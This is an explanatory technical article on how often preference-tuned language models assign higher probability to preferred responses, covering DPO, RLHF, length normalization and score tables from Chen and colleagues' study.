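# Ranking accuracy of preference-tuned language models and its relation to win rates

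## Preference data, alignment methods and win rates

Ranking accuracy measures how often a language model assigns the better of two responses the higher probability. Developers train chat assistants on large collections of such pairs, in which a person or another model has marked the better response. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured the ranking accuracy of open models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO. Most of the tuned models ordered fewer than 60% of the examples correctly on common datasets, while random guessing would order 50% of simple pairs correctly. The low accuracy is puzzling because one would expect this training to teach models to order most pairs correctly, and because judges tend to like the responses of models trained this way.

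A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. This works for any text, including text the model would never write itself. Researchers write the probability of a response y to a prompt x as π(y | x) and call the model a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning.

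### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better response. By convention, y_w (for "winner") is the preferred or chosen response and y_l (for "loser") is the dispreferred or rejected one. In one example from a dataset built from Reddit, someone asks how to take raspberries apart down to the individual seeds. One reply suggests an enzyme that breaks down cellulose, and the other discusses how raspberry stains fade from a dress. The label marks the reply that readers favoured.

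Preference labels usually don't show how much raters disagree. Chen and colleagues write α for the share of raters who prefer one response to the other, and note that the vast majority of datasets either have a single rater for each pair or publish only the combined label. A pair on which nearly everyone agrees therefore looks the same in the data as one that splits raters almost evenly.

To get from verdicts to something a model can learn, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden quality score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring y₁ to y₂ is

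$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The result depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so equal rewards give 50%, and adding the same amount to both leaves the probability unchanged.

The Bradley-Terry assumption is stronger than it looks. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), raters prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, which implies that they prefer A to C with probability of about 0.778. This follows because the odds multiply under Bradley-Terry, and odds of 1.5 to 1 (0.6) times about 2.33 to 1 (0.7) give 3.5 to 1, or about 0.778. Real raters may not follow this pattern. A group of people can even prefer A to B, B to C and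 C to A, a cycle that no set of rewards can reproduce.

### Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

Before preference training, developers usually adapt the model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make each token of those answers more probable. Some use separate instruction data, while others use the preferred responses from the dataset they will later use for preference training. A frozen copy of the SFT model usually serves as the reference model, π_ref, and preference training limits how far the policy moves from it.

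In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the next step is to fit a reward model. In the classic recipe the SFT model writes two responses to each prompt and human raters pick one. The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset, where r_φ is the reward model and φ stands for its adjustable parameters. This is Bradley-Terry turned into a loss: the loss shrinks as the reward of the preferred response pulls ahead of the other.

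Only then does reinforcement learning begin. The policy π_θ, with parameters θ, writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to score higher. The objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses to them. The second term is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. To compute it, one takes the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability for a response, and averages over responses that the policy itself produces. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If the reference model splits its probability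 evenly between two responses and the policy shifts to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37 (in natural logarithms).

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a smaller β lets the policy move further to increase reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

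### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is cumbersome because it takes several models and the policy must keep generating text while it trains. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, targets the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The derivation, which also appears in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), starts from a known fact about the RLHF objective. For any reward function r, one can write down the policy that maximises it exactly:

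$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it runs over every possible response. But the equation can be solved for the reward instead:

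$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the raters' preferences in terms of the policy and the reference model alone. Fitting it to the data gives the DPO loss, which for a single pair is

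$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_w) - u_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \text{where } u_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over the preference dataset, in which each prompt x has a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l. The implicit reward of a response, u_θ, is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The difference between the two responses' implicit rewards is the reward margin. As before, π_θ is the policy in training, π_ref is the frozen reference model and σ is the logistic function. The positive coefficient β is the same as in RLHF, but here it scales the log-ratios instead of a separate penalty. With a small β, the policy has to move far from the reference model before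 the loss falls much.

At the start of training, the policy usually equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is −log σ(0), or about 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred response 148 times as probable as it was, without changing the probability of the rejected one. The log of 148 is about 5, so the margin is 0.5 and the loss drops to about 0.474. For a response of 100 tokens, a 148-fold increase is an average rise of about 5% in the probability of each token.

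Rafailov and colleagues also show that the gradient of the loss increases the log-probability of the preferred response and decreases that of the dispreferred one. Each pair's weight is close to one when the implicit rewards order it badly wrong, and falls towards zero as the preferred response's implicit reward rises further above the other's. A naive version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

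### Where the pairs come from

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy on six public datasets, which differ considerably in where their responses and preference judgments came from.

| Dataset | Source of the responses | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's language models | Crowdworkers |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | Reddit votes, with timing taken into account |
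| StackExchange Preferences | Stack Exchange users | Votes and whether the answer was the selected one |
| UltraFeedback | Four language models per prompt, from a pool of 17 | GPT-4 |
| AlpacaFarm cross-annotations | Language models | Several human raters per pair |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | Language models | Chen and colleagues describe the dataset only as synthetic |

HH-RLHF (HH for "helpful and harmless") is a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with language models and choose between two replies at each turn. The workers were mostly left to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Those on the helpfulness task chose the better reply, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour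 and chose the more harmful reply, so their choices must be reversed to train a harmless assistant. The dataset's size depends on which parts are counted. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lists 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, while Rafailov and colleagues worked with 170,000 dialogues. Chen and colleagues used the helpfulness portion to score open models.

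The Reddit and Stack Exchange data involve no hired raters. Hugging Face's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* derives 385,000 preferences from votes, according to its dataset card. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so a higher score is better evidence that readers found a comment more helpful when that comment was posted later than the one it outscored. According to the card, scores are public and a high score attracts further votes, so the label may differ from what readers voting independently would have chosen.

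*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 instead of human raters. The dataset has 63,967 prompts, each with four responses drawn from a pool of models. GPT-4 scored the four responses together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Chen and colleagues counted an example as correct only if a model reproduced the order of all four responses, which is much harder than choosing between two.

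AlpacaFarm's validation split is small, but unlike the others, it has public individual votes from four people on each pair, so one can estimate α.

### Win rates, on-policy and off-policy

Developers usually judge a finished assistant by what it writes, not by how it ranks other people's text. The usual measure is the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's response to a comparison response to the same prompt. Zhang and Ranganath define it as the probability that the model's response beats the comparison response, averaged over prompts and over responses sampled from each side. In practice, evaluators sample responses to a set of prompts, ask the judge which response in each pair is better, and count how often the model wins. Against an equally good opponent, the expected win rate is 50%. A win rate means little unless the opponent is specified, since it may be another model,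 a human writer or the preferred response already in the dataset.

The judge can be a person. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to play the assistant and found that crowdworkers preferred the company's model to the writers about 57% of the time, but advised treating this result with caution. Human judgments are slow and expensive, so a language model is often the judge instead. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare machine summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. The DPO model won about 61% of these comparisons and the PPO model 57%, each at its best setting.

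Win rate is an on-policy measure because it uses responses sampled from the current model, whereas ranking accuracy is off-policy because it uses responses written beforehand, often by other models or by people. Most of the text in the six datasets is off-policy for any model one might test, with a few exceptions such as Llama 2 7B Chat, which generated some of the responses in UltraFeedback.

The same distinction applies to training. PPO is on-policy, since the policy keeps generating new responses for the reward model to score. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. Its inventors envisioned sampling those pairs from the reference model, but they also expected people to reuse public datasets. When the model behind a dataset was unavailable, they fine-tuned a substitute on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,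 models differ in their writing patterns, and training is more effective with preference data from a closely related model than with data pooled from many popular ones. Bai and colleagues took an intermediate approach, collecting new comparisons on their latest models and retraining about once a week.

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. In a later study of DPO and two related methods, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that win rates first rose and then fell as this divergence grew.

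### Why developers expected better rankings

There were good reasons to expect preference training to raise ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues trace the expectation to the older field of preference learning, whose algorithms are meant to rank preferred outputs above dispreferred ones, and they name several methods for language models designed to do the same. The expectation is also intuitive, because an assistant samples its answers from its own distribution, so a model that gives good responses more probability than bad ones should write good ones more often.

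DPO seemed to train for ranking accuracy most directly, because its loss is a classification loss on the same pairs used to measure ranking accuracy. Rafailov and colleagues wrote in the introduction to their paper that the DPO update "increases the relative log probability of preferred to dispreferred responses". This describes only the direction of change, so the preferred response need not end up more probable than the rejected one. If a model starts out giving the rejected response a hundred times the probability of the preferred one, training can cut that factor to ten, and the model will still rank the pair incorrectly.

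## How ranking accuracy is computed

Computing ranking accuracy requires no text generation, since the evaluator only scores existing responses. Chen and colleagues give a policy π_θ a score of 1 on a pair if its probability for the preferred response, π_θ(y_w | x), is at least as high as its probability for the rejected one, π_θ(y_l | x). Otherwise the score is 0.

The ranking accuracy on a dataset is the average of this score over all its pairs. The score is the same whether the preferred response is slightly more probable than the other or a trillion times more probable.

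### From token probabilities to a score

To score a response, one appends it to the prompt, runs the model over the combined text and reads off the probability of each token in the response. Programs usually add the logarithms of these probabilities instead of multiplying them:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_{<t} stands for the response tokens before it, and |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The sum excludes the prompt's tokens. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so a total closer to zero means a more probable response.

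The logarithms also prevent a rounding error. A 120-token response with an average log-probability of −0.9 per token has a total log-probability of −108, or a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a positive number that small, so a program that multiplied the probabilities would store zero. Two long responses would tie at zero, and the pair would count as correct because the definition only requires the preferred response to be *at least* as probable.

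For each dataset, Chen and colleagues computed ranking accuracy on a random sample of 1,000 examples, taken from the test split where one existed. With 1,000 pairs and a score near 50%, the 95% margin of sampling error is about three percentage points, so a model that scores 52% may be no better than chance.

### Chance levels

The chance level is 50% for a simple pair. For UltraFeedback, a model has to reproduce the order of all four responses, which have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so the chance level is 1 in 24, or 4.2%. Chen and colleagues apply the same exact-match rule to StackExchange Preferences, which can also have more than two responses to a prompt. The chance level for three responses is 1 in 6, or 16.7%, so a dataset that mixes prompts with two and three responses has a chance level between 16.7% and 50%.

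Exact match gives no partial credit. Four responses form six pairs, and a model that swaps only the second-best and third-best responses orders five of those pairs correctly. It still scores zero on the example, as does a model that reverses the entire order. Exact match also requires a single correct order. Chen and colleagues assume one exists, and note that how best to combine several raters' rankings is an open research question.

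Scores on the same dataset can therefore be very different. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure ranking accuracy on pairs, which they call "absolute agreement rate", and report 55.9% for a Llama 3 8B model after DPO training on UltraFeedback. Every model that Chen and colleagues tested on UltraFeedback scored much lower, below 4%, mostly because their scoring rule requires an exact match over four responses.

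Random guessing scores 50% on pairs, but a language model that has learned nothing about quality can score higher or lower. For example, a model that gives every token the same probability would always rank the shorter response higher, because the probability of a shorter response is a product of fewer factors below one. If the preferred response were the longer one in 60% of pairs, this model would score 40%. A score below 50% is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to favour bad responses.

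### Length normalization

The same effect works against longer responses in real models, since each additional token can only lower the total probability. It matters here because the preferred response in a pair is usually the longer one, as Chen and colleagues note from earlier work on RLHF. To compensate, they also compute a length-normalized ranking accuracy, which replaces the probability of each response with the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

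$$\tilde{\pi}_\theta(y \mid x) = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)^{1/|y|}$$

The log of the geometric mean of the token probabilities is the total log-probability divided by the number of tokens, so comparing two geometric means gives the same ranking as comparing two average log-probabilities per token.

Dividing by length doesn't remove its influence, however. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced a training method that uses the average log-probability as its reward, and measured how this average varies with length on held-out data. Longer responses tended to have higher averages. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rank orders on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.59 for a DPO model and 0.34 for a SimPO model. If raters also tend to prefer longer responses, length alone can raise a model's normalized accuracy, just as it can lower its raw accuracy.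 Neither version measures quality alone, so it makes sense to report both, as Chen and colleagues do.

They are still sceptical of the normalized version, because nobody knows how to sample from length-normalized probabilities. A chat model produces a given response with probability equal to the product of its token probabilities. The normalized version uses the geometric mean of those probabilities instead, and these means don't add up to one across all possible responses, so they don't form a probability distribution.

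Meng and colleagues view the average log-probability more favourably. They describe it as approximately the quantity that guides generation, and point out that it is commonly used to rank candidates in beam search, which extends several partial responses in parallel and keeps the best. This argument is fair for systems that use beam search, but it applies less well to chat models, including their own. They sampled responses for the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, and for Arena-Hard they used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Neither procedure ranks complete responses by their average log-probability.

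### Ties

A tie can occur in the model's scores or in the raters' votes. When the model gives both responses exactly the same probability, the definition above counts the pair as correct. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead gives half a point for a tie when measuring reward model accuracy. Exact ties between two long responses are rare, so the scoring rule for ties seldom matters for a trained policy.

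The scoring of ties greatly affects implicit reward accuracy at the start of DPO training, when every implicit reward is zero and so every pair is a tie. Accuracy is 50% if a tie counts as half a point, 100% if it counts as a full point, and 0% if the preferred response must have a strictly higher reward. Charts of implicit reward accuracy during training can therefore start at any of these three values even if the models are identical.

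The four raters in the AlpacaFarm data can split two against two, producing a tie. For these pairs, Chen and colleagues count the model as correct only if its probabilities for the two responses differ by less than 0.01. This tolerance is reasonable for length-normalized probabilities. For instance, average log-probabilities of −0.9 and −1.0 correspond to geometric mean token probabilities of 0.407 and 0.368, which are too far apart to count as tied. With raw probabilities, almost any two responses of more than a few dozen tokens count as tied, because both probabilities are very close to zero.

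Adding the tied pairs should therefore have raised the raw scores, but the published raw scores fell by five to six points for every model. Zephyr 7B DPO, for example, fell from 42.1% to 36.4%. The calculation may have applied the tolerance to log-probabilities, which rarely come within 0.01 of each other for two responses, but this is a guess. The main comparison across datasets excludes ties, so it is unaffected.

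### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Papers on preference training often report a "reward accuracy", which is easy to confuse with ranking accuracy. For a DPO model it usually means implicit reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. The implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model's, whereas ranking accuracy depends only on the trained model's probabilities.

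Their relation is easiest to see with two log-ratios. Let Δ_θ be the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for the preferred response to its probability for the rejected one. Let c, the reference log-ratio, be the same quantity for the reference model but with the rejected response in the numerator, so c is positive when the reference model ranks the pair wrongly.

The policy ranks the pair correctly when Δ_θ ≥ 0. The implicit reward ranks it correctly when Δ_θ + c > 0. The coefficient β is positive and scales both implicit rewards equally, so it does not affect which is higher.

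Suppose c is 10, meaning the reference model's log-probability is 10 higher for the rejected response than for the preferred one. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly as soon as training narrows that gap at all, but the policy ranks it correctly only after the gap closes completely. The opposite can happen when c is −10. If training shrinks the preferred response's lead from 10 to 3, the policy still ranks the pair correctly but the implicit reward does not.

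The separate reward model used in RLHF has its own ranking accuracy. Razin and colleagues explain that developers can build an explicit and an implicit reward model from the same language model, with the same preference data and the same loss, so that the two differ only in how they calculate the reward. The explicit model's reward is a weighted sum, with learned weights, of the numbers in the network's internal representation of the prompt and response.

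For RLHF models, Chen and colleagues compute ranking accuracy on the final policy, and they distinguish it from the results of RewardBench, a benchmark that measures reward accuracy. They use the policy because it and the explicit reward model are different networks by the end of training, so a good score for the reward model doesn't show that the policy trained against it ranks responses well.

### One pair, three scores

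The measures can give different results for the same pair of responses, as a made-up example shows. The preferred response has 120 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.9 under the policy, for a total of −108. The rejected response has 80 tokens with an average of −1.0, for a total of −80. Under the reference model, the totals are −115 for the preferred response and −82 for the rejected one.

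| Measure | Preferred response | Rejected response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability (ranking accuracy) | −108 | −80 | Wrong |
| Average log-probability per token (length-normalized ranking accuracy) | −0.9 | −1.0 | Right |
| Implicit reward with β = 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Right |

The policy gives the rejected response a total probability e²⁸ times that of the preferred response, a factor of more than a trillion, mainly because the preferred response is 40 tokens longer. To match that total at its present length, the preferred response would need an average log-probability of about −0.67, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 51%. Its typical token probability is 41%, already higher than the rejected response's 37%.

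Each response's implicit reward is β times the change in its total log-probability during training. The preferred response's log-probability rose by 7, from −115 to −108, and the rejected response's rose by only 2, from −82 to −80, so the rewards are 0.7 and 0.2. In terms of the log-ratios, c is 33 and Δ_θ is −28. Their sum is 5, which is positive, so the implicit rewards rank the two responses correctly. The gap between the two log-probabilities has narrowed by only 5 of the 33 units needed to correct the policy's raw ranking.

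The pair also shows that a correct normalized ranking doesn't necessarily come from preference training. The reference model's averages are about −0.96 for the preferred response and −1.03 for the rejected one, so the normalized order was already correct before that training.

### How often the orders disagree after DPO

Meng and colleagues measured how often such disagreements occur. After training a model with DPO, they checked whether the implicit reward and the average log-probability each ordered the UltraFeedback training pairs correctly. In almost half of the pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly, the preferred response had a *lower* average log-probability than the rejected one. Success on a pair by DPO's own measure was therefore a poor predictor of correct ranking by average log-probability. Because these pairs came from the training set, unfamiliar data cannot explain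 the disagreement.

Yuan and colleagues summarise this result by saying that the implicit reward order and the likelihood order agree only about 50% of the time. The detailed finding is slightly narrower, since it covers only pairs with a correct implicit reward order. If most training pairs fall into that group, overall agreement should also be near half. The likelihood here is length-normalized, so the figure doesn't measure how often implicit rewards disagree with raw probabilities.

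SimPO removes the mismatch because its reward is the average log-probability times a constant, which makes its reward accuracy equal to its length-normalized ranking accuracy. Meng and colleagues report a higher reward accuracy for SimPO than for DPO, but they are comparing different quantities because each model defines reward differently.

### The case for the policy's own probabilities

Chen and colleagues prefer ranking accuracy to implicit reward accuracy because a deployed model samples its responses from π_θ, not from the ratio of π_θ to π_ref. If π_θ gives a worse response more probability than a better one, the model is more likely to generate the worse one, however much training has improved the ratio.

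This is a good reason to look at the policy's own probabilities, but they don't perfectly match real use. Developers often sample at a "temperature" below 1, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens at each step. Meng and colleagues, for example, used temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9 on AlpacaEval 2. Lowering the temperature makes the probabilities of complete responses differ from those used to compute ranking accuracy, and it can change which of two responses is more probable. Both responses in a typical pair are also so improbable that the model will almost certainly never write either word for word.

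Implicit reward accuracy remains a better check than ranking accuracy on whether DPO has fitted its training data, because the DPO loss depends on the implicit rewards. Neither measure was meant to grade assistants. Chen and colleagues "do not advocate for ranking accuracy as a metric of model quality" and instead use it to study what preference training does to a model. They point out that a model could classify preference pairs very well and still write poor text.

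## What tuned models score on standard datasets

Four of the models Chen and colleagues scored were preference-tuned: Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, Tulu 2 DPO 7B and Zephyr 7B DPO. On the test split of HH-RLHF, these models gave the preferred response the higher total probability in only 46% to 47% of pairs. On the test split of Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), the figure was 23% to 24%. Even with length normalization, none scored above 53% on HH-RLHF or 46% on SHP.

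The other ten models in the survey's tables had no preference training. They include pretrained models, such as Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and the much smaller GPT-2, and models with only supervised fine-tuning, such as Vicuna 7B and Zephyr 7B SFT. The paper's text gives a total of 16 models, but its tables list 14. The table below gives the lowest and highest scores in each group, in per cent.

| Dataset and split | Raw, four tuned models | Raw, ten other models | Normalized, four tuned models | Normalized, ten other models |
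|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test | 46.1–46.7 | 45.5–46.7 | 50.9–52.5 | 49.5–52.9 |
| HH-RLHF, train | 46.2–47.0 | 46.0–46.8 | 52.6–55.4 | 52.7–55.6 |
| SHP, test | 23.1–24.2 | 23.4–24.8 | 42.5–45.3 | 40.6–44.9 |
| SHP, train | 35.2–35.9 | 35.1–35.6 | 56.7–60.3 | 56.3–59.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, validation, no ties | 39.1–42.1 | 40.2–42.1 | 53.4–55.6 | 49.8–54.5 |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, train | 75.4–79.6 | 65.9–78.9 | 56.6–95.1 | 81.5–94.3 |
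| StackExchange Preferences, train (exact match) | 12.8–22.3 | 12.7–22.6 | 32.1–33.0 | 28.3–33.2 |
| UltraFeedback, train (exact match of four) | 1.2–1.8 | 1.3–1.7 | 2.5–3.5 | 2.1–2.9 |

Scores for models with and without preference training overlap in every row, so it would be hard to tell from a model's scores alone which group it belongs to.

### Before and after preference training

These ranges mix models of different sizes from different developers, so comparing each tuned model with the model it started from is more informative. For Zephyr and Tulu 2, the survey includes the SFT model, so the comparison covers only DPO. For Llama 2 and Gemma, it includes only the pretrained model, so the comparison covers both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

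The next table shows the change in percentage points, with the raw score first and the length-normalized score second.

| Dataset | Zephyr, SFT to DPO | Tulu 2, SFT to DPO | Llama 2, pretrained to Chat | Gemma, pretrained to IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test | +0.3 / +1.4 | −0.6 / −0.4 | −0.1 / −0.1 | +0.2 / +0.6 |
| SHP, test | −0.1 / −1.4 | 0.0 / +0.9 | −0.7 / −1.0 | 0.0 / +1.1 |
| AlpacaFarm | +0.6 / −0.2 | +0.2 / +0.2 | −1.9 / +0.4 | −1.3 / +2.0 |
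| Synthetic Instruct | +0.7 / +0.8 | −0.1 / +0.1 | −2.5 / +0.9 | −0.4 / −36.5 |
| StackExchange | 0.0 / +0.8 | −0.3 / −0.3 | −0.5 / −0.9 | −9.6 / +1.4 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.3 / +0.8 | +0.3 / −0.2 | −0.5 / −0.2 | −0.1 / +0.1 |

Of the 24 changes in the Zephyr and Tulu 2 columns, 13 are gains, nine are losses and two are zero. The average change is a gain of about 0.2 points, and none exceeds 1.4 points in either direction.

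Each score has a margin of sampling error of about three points. If two models were scored on separate samples, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 2.2 points, and a gap of less than about four points could easily be chance. But Chen and colleagues probably used the same 1,000 pairs for every model, because the raw HH-RLHF test scores of all 14 models lie within 1.2 points of each other, much closer than separate samples would normally produce. An unlucky sample would then lower all the scores together, so the noise between models is probably smaller. Even so, changes of a few tenths of a point that go both ways are not evidence of improvement.

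The two large drops in the Gemma column look more like measurement problems than effects of training. On raw StackExchange, Gemma 7B IT scores 12.8%, nearly the same as Pythia 1.4B (12.7%), an unrelated pretrained model, while the other 12 models all score between 21% and 23%. On AlpacaFarm, including tied pairs lowers Gemma 7B IT's normalized score by 40 points, compared with 10 to 18 points for the other models. It seems safest to give this model's outlying scores little weight.

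A more serious limitation is that the models weren't trained on most of these datasets. Zephyr's DPO step used UltraFeedback, which contains GPT-4's preferences, and there is no strong reason why learning those should help a model rank Reddit comments. On UltraFeedback, Zephyr's normalized score rose from 2.7% to 3.5%, the largest gain among the four models but only eight more examples in 1,000. Chen and colleagues could not tell which preference datasets many of the other models were trained on, because the developers had not documented it.

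Supervised fine-tuning doesn't seem to improve ranking accuracy either. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on the preferred responses and found no significant increase. They did not find this surprising, since training on the preferred responses alone teaches a model nothing about how they compare with the rejected ones.

### Why raw scores fall below chance

A raw score of 24% on pairs is too far below 50% to be due to chance. It is low mainly because preferred responses tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers a response's total probability.

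The raw scores barely depend on the model, which fits this explanation. GPT-2, a 2019 model, scores 46.0% on the HH-RLHF test split and 23.9% on SHP. Llama 2 7B Chat, which is far more capable and has had preference training, scores 46.2% and 23.1%. The two models are unlikely to share a standard of helpfulness, but both assign lower total probability to longer texts. Always choosing the shorter response would probably give similar scores, although the survey's tables don't include that baseline.

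Length normalization raises scores by 3 to 7 points on the HH-RLHF test split, 9 to 17 on AlpacaFarm and 17 to 22 on the SHP test split. This suggests that length and preference are more closely linked in SHP's Reddit data than in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data.

*Data Checklist* (2024) supports this with a different method. It used T5-base, a small language model, to estimate how much response length reveals about which response people preferred. Length was informative in both SHP and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, more so in SHP, but in both datasets the text contained further information about the preference. The researchers also repeated the shorter response in each pair until it was as long as the other. The SHP pairs still contained usable information, but less than before, so part of the signal had been in the relative lengths alone.

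The tendency to favour longer responses extends beyond these two datasets. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) examined reward models for three kinds of preference data: human judgments of answers to questions, Stack Exchange votes and synthetic comparisons of dialogues. Rewards correlated strongly with response length. For the question-answering and dialogue data, most of the improvement in reward from PPO came from longer outputs, and rewards improved little among outputs of similar length. These results concern what reward models learn from the labels, so they are only indirect evidence about the labels themselves.

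*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) models users' choices between responses. In its model, a response one standard deviation longer than another wins 60% of the time. A user with average tastes picks a response with a perfect accuracy score over an otherwise similar one that scores 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time.

Length cannot explain everything, though, because normalized scores on the SHP test split are still only 41% to 45%, too far below 50% to be sampling error. On the training split they are 56% to 60%. Prior exposure to the training pairs does not explain this gap, because GPT-2 came out years before the dataset and its normalized score is also 16 points higher on the training split. The pairs in the two samples must therefore differ in some way. Raw scores are also about 12 points higher on the training split, so the preferred comment may be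 the shorter one more often there. The score varies far more between the two samples of SHP than between models.

### How well the 60% claim holds up

Almost all tuned models have a ranking accuracy below 60% on the three pairwise datasets with human preferences (HH-RLHF, SHP and AlpacaFarm). The only exceptions are Gemma 7B IT (60.3%) and Llama 2 7B Chat (60.0%), both on the SHP training split and only with length normalization. No tuned model reaches 50% on these datasets by raw probability. Even with length normalization, scores on the HH-RLHF test split are statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

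Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise is a clear exception. The four tuned models score 75% to 80% on it by raw probability, and three of them score 94% to 95% with normalization. Preference training explains little of this, because Llama 2 7B scores 93.6% before fine-tuning and even GPT-2 scores 81.5%. The dataset's name suggests that GPT-J, an open model from 2021, wrote some of the responses. If those are mostly the rejected ones, the pairs may be easy, since an ordinary language model can often assign low probability to clumsy or off-topic text.

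Scores on UltraFeedback are below 4%, but a random ranking of four responses would match exactly only 4.2% of the time. These scores therefore shouldn't count as support for the claim, even though they look like the strongest evidence for it.

A model with a modest ability to rank responses can still have an exact-match score in the low single digits. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, measured both pairwise accuracy and exact match on prompts with five responses each. Ranking by normalized probability, the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B model ordered 67.9% of the pairs correctly but got the full order right for only 3.0% of prompts, which is still well above the 0.8% expected by chance.

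All 14 models in the survey score below 4.2% on UltraFeedback, which is still strange. Length probably accounts for the raw scores, since a model that tends to rank longer responses lower will often reverse the labelled order. The normalized scores of 2.1% to 3.5% are harder to explain. One guess is that ties lower them. GPT-4 scores responses on a five-point scale, so two responses to a prompt can easily get the same score. If the scoring code gives tied responses equal ranks, no strict ordering by the model can match them, and the true chance level is below 4.2%.

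The StackExchange scores are also hard to interpret, because the chance level depends on how many prompts have more than two answers. Without the two exact-match datasets, the evidence for the headline result comes from three datasets of human preferences, and one synthetic dataset is a counterexample.

### Later measurements on UltraFeedback pairs

Later studies fill part of this gap by measuring ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. Yuan and colleagues computed raw probabilities on the full training split, about 61,000 pairs, for three versions of Llama 3 8B: the pretrained model, an SFT model and a model trained further with SimPO. The versions with more training ranked more pairs correctly, but even the SimPO model gave the chosen response the higher probability in only about 55% of pairs.

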